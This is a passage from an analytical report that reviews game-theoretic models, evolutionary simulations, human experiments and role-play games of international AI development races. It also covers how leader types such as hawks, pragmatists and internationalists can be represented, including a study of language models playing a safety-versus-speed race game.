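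These results assume that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a setting called decisiveness that controls how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance when it is 20. The paper finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that making capabilities public is safer than leaving each state to know only its own, except when decisiveness is high. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut safety drastically, and the second effect outweighs the first only when a narrow lead nearly settles the race. So whether an internationalist's proposal for openness helps depends on how predictable AI research is rather than on the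 leaders.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that overestimating a rival can lead a state to put too much into speed. They cite Albert Einstein, who regretted his part in the atomic bomb and said he would not have helped if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In a simulation, this error could make a leader with little enmity behave like a hawk.

### Falling behind and catching up

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, instead models two states whose knowledge of a risky technology grows during the race. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the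 third and highest level of knowledge can use the technology without danger. The winner receives 0, the loser receives −*e*, and both receive −1 after a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is again between 0 and 1, so even a very hostile state would rather lose than share a disaster.

The risk depends on enmity, on the gap in knowledge and on how much safety a state gives up for a more powerful version of the technology. More enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, while the other two can raise or lower it. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to take dangerous shortcuts to build it first, but a state like Russia might.

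Making the technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and using the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the powerful version carries a 25% risk, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. The overall chance of disaster is then about 4%. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 15%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the overall chance rises to about 16%. Further safety improvements lower it, but even when the powerful version's risk is 6% per use, the overall chance is about 6%, still above the original 4%.

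This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks when each one seems less dangerous. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who would have used the powerful version anyway. A safety technique that backfires between two moderately hostile states can therefore help two hawks. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it has greatly reduced the risk, or concentrate on making the weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. They mention fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments to field them while much of the danger remains. A game in which sharing safety research always lowers the risk gives an internationalist leader an advantage that this model does not support.

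A close race can be either more or less dangerous than an uneven one. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the finish. Runners who are level can hope to win without cheating, and those far behind give up, but one who is slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner. In another of their examples, the weaker version of the technology carries a 1% risk and the powerful one 11%. Suppose a single use of the laggard's technology has a 12% chance of ending the race, in victory or disaster. If enmity is below about 0.17, both states wait until the technology is safe. At somewhat higher enmity, the laggard still waits, but both states deploy the weaker version if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. At high enmity, the laggard gambles on technology it barely understands, and helping it catch up would reduce the risk.

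The pattern survived several changes to the model, including more than two states and a technology that never becomes fully safe. But the model has no cost of effort, and a leading state cannot end the race by making its rival give up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model to argue for closing or widening the gap between great powers. They think reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy the technology, may work better.

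In a related model, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing, meaning each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. It would suit a pragmatist, who need not trust the rival or care about its welfare to accept it.

### Beliefs about the prize and the rival

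Enmity represents what a leader wants, but leaders who want the same things can still disagree about the facts. In Abraham and colleagues' model, accelerating is the best response to a rival's restraint when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Here *A* and *B* are the payoffs for coming first and second, *x* is the slower country's chance of winning and *c* is the shared danger. The two presidents in the first section differed over *c*, but a different belief about *A*, *B* or *x* can also change whether a leader should accelerate.

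Suppose that both presidents put the shared danger at 10, the first mover's payoff at 100 and *x* at 0.3, and that each expects the rival to show restraint. The first president thinks the loser would be shut out of most of the benefits and puts *B* at 20, which gives 66 for accelerating and 60 for restraint. The second thinks the technology would spread quickly and puts *B* at 60, which gives 78 for accelerating and 80 for restraint. They agree about the danger, but only the second has a reason to return the rival's restraint. A president who thought that accelerating gained little, with *x* at 0.45, would hold back even if *B* were 20.

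Experts disagree about these numbers too. The shared cost *c* includes instability between great powers, for instance, but Sarah Kreps argues in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable. A leader who agreed with her would estimate a lower *c* than one who feared a crisis, without being more hostile.

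Being on the cautious side of the threshold does not guarantee restraint, because a leader must also judge what the rival will do. Let *r* be the probability, in the leader's opinion, that the rival will keep to the baseline pace. Abraham and colleagues do not use such a number, but their payoffs imply that restraint is the better choice only if:

*r* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*

With *A* at 100, *B* at 20, *x* at 0.3 and *c* at 25, the right-hand side is 16/25, so the leader needs to be at least 64% sure of the rival to hold back. A leader who is 80% sure holds back, and one who is 50% sure accelerates, though both see the same danger. If *c* were 40, being 40% sure would be enough. If *c* were below 16, the leader would accelerate no matter how much they trusted the rival.

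The model therefore represents diplomatic posture as a belief. This also explains why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification, since inspections can raise *r* without changing what anyone wants. Their historical examples of restraint between adversaries are nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention.

The repeated version of their game adds beliefs about when AGI will arrive. In each round, AGI may arrive, and if it does not, both countries receive a smaller return from ordinary AI progress. Suppose that this return is 4 each if both show restraint, 2 each if both accelerate, and 6 for a country that accelerates alone. Suppose also that *c* is 10, which makes acceleration the better choice in a single round whatever the rival does. Both countries follow the grim trigger, so after one breach both accelerate permanently.

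If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, keeping to the agreement is worth 64 to each country and breaking it is worth 62. If the chance is 80%, keeping it is worth 61 and breaking it about 64, because the game will probably end before the punishment matters. Two leaders who would race in a single round can therefore restrain each other as long as both think AGI is some way off. A briefing that AGI is imminent could end the agreement even if neither leader became more hostile.

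Abraham and colleagues keep the probability of AGI constant from round to round, but note that in practice it might rise as knowledge accumulates. An agreement that was stable at first could then fail as AGI came closer. If players' estimates of the arrival date can change during a game, its designer should expect such failures and should not attribute every late breach to a hawkish leader.

### Pre-emption and sabotage

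Under Abraham and colleagues' threshold, a large enough danger makes restraint possible. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the danger makes no difference. His players decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Deployment costs *I*, the AGI is worth *V*, and it is safe with probability *π*. If it is not safe, both players lose *D*. The player who deploys second gets a share *S* of the benefits, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

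first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it does not affect the difference between them. If *V* is 40, *π* 0.8, *D* 200, *I* 10 and *S* zero, going first is worth −18 and going second −40, so a player deploys even though it expects a loss. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the payoffs become −58 and −80, and going first is still better by 22. With the original figures, a player will deploy if the AGI is worth more than 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it by raising only the upper limit.

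The conclusion depends on what the player expects to happen if it waits. Going second means that the rival deploys. If neither deployed, neither would risk the catastrophe, and the payoff would be zero, which is better than −18. Tan explicitly treats the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose before the race begins. But their table has the same cancellation. When the rival accelerates, a president with their original payoffs gains 16 by accelerating too, whatever the value of *c*. Tan's players are in effect leaders for whom *r* is zero. Warnings about the danger will not slow such leaders down, but evidence that the rival might wait could slow them.

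Sharing the prize would also change the players' choice. In the example with *D* at 200, the suicide region disappears if the second player is guaranteed about 44% of the benefits, because players then have much less to lose by waiting. An internationalist might offer such a share in a treaty. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI privately liable for the damage, so that the two players no longer bear the same loss. Tan assumes that the second player gets almost nothing, but Abraham and colleagues consider it plausible that a country could benefit from coming second by learning from the first.

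In Tan's model, greater worry about an AI catastrophe can make a leader more willing to deploy AGI. Suppose a leader thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and the rival's with probability 0.7. With *D* at 200, deploying first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 20, which is more than the deployment cost of 10. This leader would deploy even if the AGI had no economic value. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. Two leaders who each believe that their own engineers are more careful will both have this incentive, though at most one of them can be right.

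Leaders may also be able to slow the rival down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a game where mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but each side's dominant strategy leads to mutual sabotage. He then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Cooperation on non-proliferation becomes possible only when he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Repeated play encourages restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but discourages it in Root's, so a designer cannot assume that a longer game will favour the pragmatist.

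Sabotage may be less practical than payoff tables suggest. Some strategists have proposed that rivals could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat is not credible. If that is right, a game that lets every leader order effective sabotage will overstate how often real leaders, especially hawks, would attempt it.

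### Which numbers make a hawk

None of these papers calls its players hawks, pragmatists or internationalists. The following assignment is an interpretation:

| Setting | Hawk | Pragmatist | Internationalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity, *e* | Close to 1 | Moderate | Low |
| Payoff for coming second, *B* or *S* | Low | Depends on the terms | High, or raised by treaty |
| Chance that the rival holds back, *r* | Low, whatever the rival does | Follows the rival's record | High at the start |
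| Shared danger of acceleration, *c* | Low | Follows the evidence | High |

The last row is the least certain, because a hawk can fear accidents and the saviour premium can turn a leader's fear of catastrophe into a reason to race. Enmity is also ambiguous, because a leader may hate the thought of a rival's success or may only expect a victorious rival to be dangerous, and both give the same *e*. In a game with diplomacy, these two leaders should behave differently, because reassurance can change an expectation more easily than it can change hatred.

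Different combinations of payoffs and beliefs can produce the same moves. A hawkish leader who accelerates may think that the danger is small, that coming second is worthless, or that the rival is sure to cheat. The first view calls for evidence about accidents, the second for a promise to share benefits, and the third for inspections. A simulation that records only whether the leader accelerated cannot show which of these responses would have worked.

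These models fit the pragmatist least well, because their payoffs and beliefs mostly stay fixed during play. To represent this leader, a designer has to add a rule that changes *r* in response to the rival's conduct.

### Whether a state can be one player

Critics could object that all these models treat a country as one rational person. Abraham and colleagues leave firms out and assume that governments direct the pace of development, though they acknowledge that states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races. They also assume that both governments decide at the same time, and leave other timings for later work.

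Leaving out firms could change the results considerably. Suppose two countries each contain three competing laboratories, and Armstrong and colleagues' rules apply to all six. With µ and enmity both at 0.5 and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 83%, compared with 50% for two unified national teams. The increase would be smaller if laboratories minded a domestic rival's success less than a foreign one's. Even so, an internationalist president who cannot control the laboratories may preside over a more dangerous race than a moderately hostile president who can.

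The objection that these models assume too much rationality is less damaging. Armstrong and colleagues point out that teams need not calculate an equilibrium in advance, because they could reach it through small cuts in safety made in response to one another. Officials who only react to the rival's last move might reach the same equilibrium. This defence works less well for models in which the outcome depends on a belief about the rival, since a mistaken belief can last until it is too late to correct.

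In some cases, one person did make the trade-off between performance and safety that the models describe. Stafford and colleagues recount that President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He wanted to ensure a quick response even if communications failed, and he knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. In the wartime atomic bomb project, by contrast, physicists raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Presidents' estimates of the danger depend on whether such warnings reach them.

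The objection is strongest against claims about the effect of changing leaders. Suppose, very crudely, that a country's enmity is the average of its president's enmity and that of everyone else with influence over the AI programme. If the president's is 0.25 and the others' is 1, the country's is 0.625. Two such countries, with µ at 0.5 and no information about capabilities, face a 60% chance of disaster. If hawks with an enmity of 1 replaced both presidents, the chance would rise to 75%, an increase of 15 percentage points. In a model that equated each country with its president, the chance would rise from zero to 75%, an increase five times as large.

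## Leaders as fixed strategies: evolutionary models and race experiments

Evolutionary game theory represents each player as a fixed strategy. This is a more natural way to represent a pragmatist's responses to a rival than using payoffs and beliefs. An evolutionary model shows which strategies spread when players copy those who are doing well, and the players do not have to calculate an equilibrium or form beliefs about each other.

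### A race between three strategies

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers for supremacy in some field of AI. In each round, every developer acts either safely, at a cost of *c* and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a speed of *s* > 1. Reaching supremacy takes *W* rounds for a developer that always acts safely, but only *W*/*s* for one that always acts unsafely.

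In each round, the two developers share a small benefit *b* from their products so far, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize *B*, which the developers split if they tie. Acting unsafely risks a setback that destroys everything the developer has earned. A developer that acts unsafely in every round suffers a setback with probability *p*, and one that does so in half the rounds runs half the risk. Unsafe developers also earn nothing in a round if they are caught.

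Han and colleagues compare three strategies. One developer always develops safely, another always develops unsafely, and a third, the conditionally safe developer, plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

These strategies compete in a population of 100 developers, who race one another in pairs. From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. If the other earns *d* more, the chance of switching is:

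1 / (1 + exp(−*βd*))

The setting *β* controls how strongly success attracts imitators. If *β* is 0.1, a developer has a 50% chance of copying another that earns the same and a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 more. Developers occasionally try a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return. The model outputs the share of time that the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

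In the paper's main example of a short race, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds and *s* is 1.5. The prize is then worth 100 for each round of safe work, and the other sums are too small to matter. The average payoffs per round are roughly:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 150 × (1 − *p*) | 75 × (1 − *p*) |

Two safe developers share the prize of 100. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins all of it in two thirds of the time, which works out to 150 per round before accounting for setbacks.

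If *p* is 0.6, an unsafe developer earns 60 against a safe rival and 30 against an unsafe one. Cutting corners earns more than safety in both cases, so it spreads until everyone earns 30, although everyone could have earned 50 if all had been safe. If *p* is 0.9, an unsafe developer earns only 15 or 7.5. Safety then earns more against a safe rival but still earns less against an unsafe one, so the outcome depends on which strategy does better in a population split evenly between the two. Safe developers would average 25 there and unsafe ones about 11, so safety spreads.

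In a short race with *p* above 1 − 1/*s*, developers are better off if all of them are safe, but safety spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because imitation there leads to a worse result for every developer. A larger speed advantage raises both limits. More competitors raise only the upper one, because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from the rest. With five developers in each race, safety spreads only if *p* is above 0.94.

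Conditional safety, which means starting safely and then copying the rival's last move, does no better than unconditional safety in a short race. Copying often works well in repeated games, because a player who gets cheated once loses little and then stops cooperating. In a short race, a developer that starts safely against an unsafe rival is behind after one round, and matching the rival's speed afterwards never closes the gap. A pragmatic leader who waits for proof of bad faith before speeding up therefore loses the race.

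Conditional safety does much better in a long race. Over a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 per round, so the outcome depends on the benefit *b* of 4 and the safety cost *c* of 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each before setbacks are counted. If nobody detects unsafe work, conditional safety spreads when *p* is above 0.25, while unconditional safety spreads only when *p* is above 0.64. Abraham and colleagues' grim trigger likewise keeps two countries restrained only if AGI is probably some way off.

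Part of this success comes from a generous assumption in Han and colleagues' payoff table, where a conditional developer that has switched to unsafe work earns as much as its rival but never suffers a setback. If it ran the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would spread only when *p* was above 0.5.

That is also the level above which developers in the long race are better off if all of them are safe. On the original assumption, when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5, conditional developers keep the race safe although everyone would get a higher payoff from cutting corners. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in a long race. Their conclusion counts only the developers' payoffs, and a government would also have to count harm to the public.

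Han and colleagues also tested a version in which one developer's setback destroys its rival's earnings too. The limits for a short race stay the same. In a long race, unsafe behaviour spreads more easily, because acting safely no longer protects a developer from its rival's mistakes. By their formula, the level of *p* at which unconditional safety starts to spread rises from 0.64 to 0.74.

### Matching the strategies to leader types

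The always-safe developer can be read as an internationalist, the always-unsafe one as a hawk and the conditional one as a pragmatist. The conditional strategy is the closest match, since it cooperates first and then copies the rival's last move. But it copies that move whatever the reason for it, while a pragmatic president would probably treat a laboratory accident differently from a deliberate breach of an agreement.

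The other two matches are weaker. In a short race, an always-unsafe developer ends up with almost nothing if its rival wins, much as it would after a setback, so its enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense is close to 1. But the same is true of an always-safe developer, so enmity doesn't distinguish the two. This enmity comes from losing the prize, not from hostility, and an always-unsafe developer would neglect safety just as readily against an ally. An always-safe developer accepts the disadvantages of caution, as an internationalist might, but an internationalist does so to obtain joint rules, and developers in the model have no way to propose or sign any.

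None of the three strategies includes threat perception as this report uses the term, because none depends on how capable the rival is or how far ahead. They also include no estimate of the rival's intentions. Han and colleagues modelled generic developers, which could be firms or states, and made no claim about national leaders.

Imitation in the model is also hard to match to real politics. It could represent a government adopting a policy that seemed to work elsewhere, or voters replacing a leader whose policy had failed. But the model requires many players who race repeatedly and watch one another's results. There are only a few great powers, and a race to AGI may happen only once, which would leave no chance to copy the winner. The model is more convincing for a series of smaller races in particular fields of AI.

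### Players with unequal connections

Han and colleagues let every developer meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) placed developers in networks where each meets only its neighbours, and kept only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies. On a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, the results hardly changed. In scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, unsafe behaviour became much less common under almost all the conditions tested.

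The players in these scale-free networks also have four connections on average, so the difference comes from how unevenly the connections are spread. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole population by focusing on a well-connected minority. A game with many countries could apply this by giving a few leaders more influence than the rest. The result hardly applies to a race between two powers, which has no hubs. It also doesn't show what happens when one country has more computing power than another, because all the players are equally capable.

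### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into a game for paid volunteers. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other participant.

A safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 points and a safe choice earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split them.

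The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose all its points. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had acted unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. In the two riskier groups, players do much better when both are always safe.

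Unconditional restraint is still easy to exploit. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who acts unsafely once against an always-safe rival wins by half a step, with only a 10% risk of a setback. That player can expect about 99 points, while the rival gets fewer than 9. An internationalist in this race would need some way to detect and respond to a single unsafe action.

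At the same maximum risk, the loser can score higher than the winner. Over nine rounds, a conditionally safe player facing an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and collects 16.6 points. The rival wins, but its expected score is only 11.8 because a setback is so likely. This happens only because the winner alone bears the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team loses its payoff in a disaster, so coming second offers no protection.

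Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, 56% of choices were unsafe in both groups. They then added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, in which 64% of choices were unsafe. This difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, so the effect of risk is uncertain. The three groups also took part on different dates, and the mix of people varied. People from South Africa made up 69% of the 10% risk group and 23% of the 60% risk group.

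They also adapted the evolutionary model to this game, adding a strategy that starts unsafely and then copies the rival. With strong imitation, the model predicts that unsafe choices drop suddenly as the maximum risk rises. By the reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*, 99% of choices should be unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. People's choices showed no such drop. The model fits them best when imitation is so weak that a player who earns 50 points more is copied 62% of the time, compared with 50% by pure chance. It then matches the general pattern of the results, but mostly by assuming a lot of noise.

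### Position or type

The experiment is one test of whether people have a stable type that determines how they race. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected this choice to predict unsafe behaviour, but it did not. The first move of the race was a slightly better predictor. People who began with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later, though this link weakened once the analysis included the rival's moves and the state of the race.

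The rival's previous choice mattered more. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had acted unsafely as after it had acted safely.

The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which a player had acted unsafely, players in the lead had a slightly higher estimated chance of acting unsafely again.

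An analysis using the registered method, which lets the general level of unsafe behaviour differ between pairs of players, supports the main findings even less. Neither the effect of the rival's last move (*p* = 0.057) nor that of position (*p* = 0.064) was significant at the usual 5% level. Part of the apparent response to the rival may therefore come from some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

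Unsafe choices tend to put players ahead in this game, so a simple comparison can make being ahead appear to cause recklessness. An experiment that gave one player a head start at random would test whether being ahead changes how players choose. A player who is behind can gain ground only in rounds when the player ahead acts safely, because nobody can move more than 1.5 steps per round.

*Humans Are More Diverse* analyses the same human data and finds a similar ranking. In a statistical model trained to predict people's choices, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight, position 14% and the player's own last move 6%. But the model's predictions were only slightly better than guessing. Position may explain unsafe choices a little better than attitude to risk does, but neither explains much.

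None of this rules out leader types, because attitude to risk is not the same as hawkishness. A hawk might dislike taking risks but still cut corners because they are certain the rival will. After the race, participants answered an open question about whether they had expected their competitor to act safely. This is closer to measuring threat perception, but the paper reports no analysis of the answers. Attitude to risk may also still matter. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, people's choices among the gambles did not predict how often they acted unsafely, but the choices did differ between people who followed different sequences of moves.

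The safest lesson for a designer is that leaders of every type should respond to what their rival does. A hawk whose moves never vary would be unlike most of the people in this experiment. It is plausible that leaders take more risks when they fall behind, and Stafford and colleagues' model gives a reason why they would. The designer should still test the game with and without a rule that makes them do so.

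### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published a month after the human experiment, put language models into the same game. It shares some authors with the earlier paper and reuses that paper's human data, so it does not independently confirm the human findings. The main comparison is between seven models, with 60 records of play each, and 340 people. Usually, two copies of the same model played each other without being told what kind of leader to be.

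Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 22% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%. Five of the models also have published figures for each level of maximum risk, based on only ten races per level:

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
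|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely 33% of the time on average, but almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at every risk level, but the rival's last move carried only 7% of the weight in predicting its choices, compared with 48% for people. Among the seven models, only Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rival's last move as much weight as people did.

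The researchers also sorted the players into four groups based on the human data. About 39% of people were cautious starters, and 50% were aggressive starters who responded to the rival's moves. The other two groups, people who tried to catch up and people who stuck to their previous choice, each made up about 6%. GPT-5-nano was a cautious starter in 99% of cases, while the three Gemini models almost never were. The percentages are rough because the boundaries between the groups are blurred, but the contrast between the models is too large to depend on exactly where those boundaries fall.

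The effect of a company's position in the race varied with the instructions. In races with three to five companies and no persona, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely in 20% of its moves when in first or joint first place and 33% when strictly last. When the prompt described an executive with a high appetite for risk, those rates were 63% in front and 50% at the back. The researchers suspect that this reversal is another case of the selection problem, in which reckless companies move to the front. For GPT-5.4-nano, position had almost no effect compared with persona.

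Seven models, two of them outside the main comparison, played all six levels of risk persona. Their unsafe play rose by between 51 and 98 percentage points from the most cautious description to the boldest. Among people, average unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% whichever gamble they had chosen. The gamble measured an attitude people already had, whereas the persona described how a model's executive behaves, so the gap is not good evidence that language models exaggerate personality. The human participants were not asked to play a reckless executive, and they might have changed their behaviour a great deal if they had been.

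It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In another test, presenting the same game with a different story changed the share of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. The researchers report no such comprehension test for the seven models in the main comparison, five of which are lightweight versions. Larger models might follow the race better. The researchers describe their behavioural findings as exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

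### When models are more extreme than people

Some of the difference in diversity comes from the design of the comparison. Sixty records of one model with one prompt are more like one person playing many times than like sixty people. The seven models together are quite diverse, with averages above and below the human average. The human data measure how much people differ from each other, so they don't show how consistent any one person would be over sixty races.

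A simulated leader is also meant to be one person, so consistency is not necessarily a fault, but the model may consistently follow the wrong strategy. A simulation that pairs personas as far apart as GPT-5.4-nano's, one almost always unsafe and the other almost never, is close to Han and colleagues' race between always-unsafe and always-safe developers. Changing leaders would have a large effect in such a simulation, but the effect would come from two strategies that few people in the experiment followed.

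The choice of model can also act as a hidden leader type. Suppose a designer uses GPT-5-nano for the American president and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the Chinese one. Even without personas, their average rates of unsafe choice differ by 66 percentage points in the two-player race, and someone who read only the results might attribute that difference to the countries. Swapping the models and running the game again would reveal the mistake. Using the same model for both seats removes the difference between the countries, but any bias in the model then affects both sides. Two copies of a cautious model, for example, could make an arms race look easy to avoid.

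The pragmatist is the type of leader that a simulation is most likely to fail to represent. A persona described only as "pragmatic" may produce unsafe choices at a fixed, middling rate, as GPT-5.4-nano did with no persona. If the leader's choices hardly change between an always-safe rival and an always-unsafe one, the simulation does not contain a pragmatist, even if its average rate of unsafe choices matches the human average.

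## Games played by people: leaders as roles and starting conditions

A person who plays a president can bluff, bear a grudge or propose a treaty nobody had thought of, and the designer doesn't have to write a rule for any of it. But the designer has less control over how the president behaves. Most designers of AI race games for people fix a leader's office and resources and let the player choose the leader's outlook. A few also fix what the leader fears or believes at the start.

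### Intelligence Rising

A group of academics has been developing the role-play game Intelligence Rising since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical game in which four teams compete as governments, such as China and the United States, and technology companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, told Axios that he prefers to run it in person because online players tend to lose interest or start answering emails.

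The earliest versions had hardly any rules. Avin and colleagues let players choose their own roles and try anything they could think of, while a facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator. They wanted players to be realistic but not too cautious, so their rule of thumb was that one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 their world had 17.1% unemployment, a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars and an AGI whose safety was in serious doubt.

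So much freedom made it hard to find patterns across games, and Avin and colleagues later built a more structured version. Its eight roles are the president and defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of the AI laboratory at Alphabet and at Tencent. Each president has to deal with a defence chief and a national technology company as well as the foreign rival. Unlike many of the formal models, the game therefore does not treat a country as one player.

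Each organisation has a limited amount of AI "talent" to spend every turn. It can put talent into research, which opens up new technologies, or into development, which turns an existing technology into a product or capability. The technologies form a tree, so players must make progress on earlier ones before they can reach later ones. Players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project. Investing in safety means moving talent away from other projects, which lowers their chance of success. For example, if a project succeeded when at least one die showed a six, a president who moved two of its six units of talent to safety work would cut its chance of success from 67% to 52%.

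Players can do their research in public or in secret, so threat perception matters, because a quiet rival may have stopped or may be hiding a project. The early structured version also had a single measure of global instability, called "world chaos", which covered the harmful side effects of AI, including the possibility that excitement about the technology would distract governments from inequality and climate change. Like the shared danger *c* in Abraham and colleagues' model, world chaos can rise for everyone because of one player's actions, but it represents general disorder more than accidents.

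The character sheets let players decide how far to trust the other side, how much risk to accept and how much weight to give a promise. One group could therefore play a president as a hawk while another played the same president as an internationalist, both within the rules.

### One game from start to finish

Gruetzemacher ran one online game for five players. Two played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet.

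The American players spent about six years of game time on an agreement to stop most work on more capable AI and concentrate on safety. The United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and safety research would be public. The agreement had no independent arbiter, and companies that nobody was playing continued their research. A clash between Chinese and American ships near Taiwan died down quickly because the agreement depended on peace.

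China had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn. A team could win by leading every other team by three points in military strength, soft power, budget or cyber power for a round, and China was getting close. The American players agreed to ignore Alphabet's development of autonomous cyber weapons, which would keep China from winning. Alphabet's player used that freedom to pursue AGI instead.

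The breach turned the world against the United States, and in the game's story a populist won the American presidency. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, which left the company with one unit of talent and a single die to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but a coalition led by China had already spread its cyber forces too widely for the strike to work. China won and spent years checking the safety of its own advanced AI. After one more die roll, it deployed the AI without disaster.

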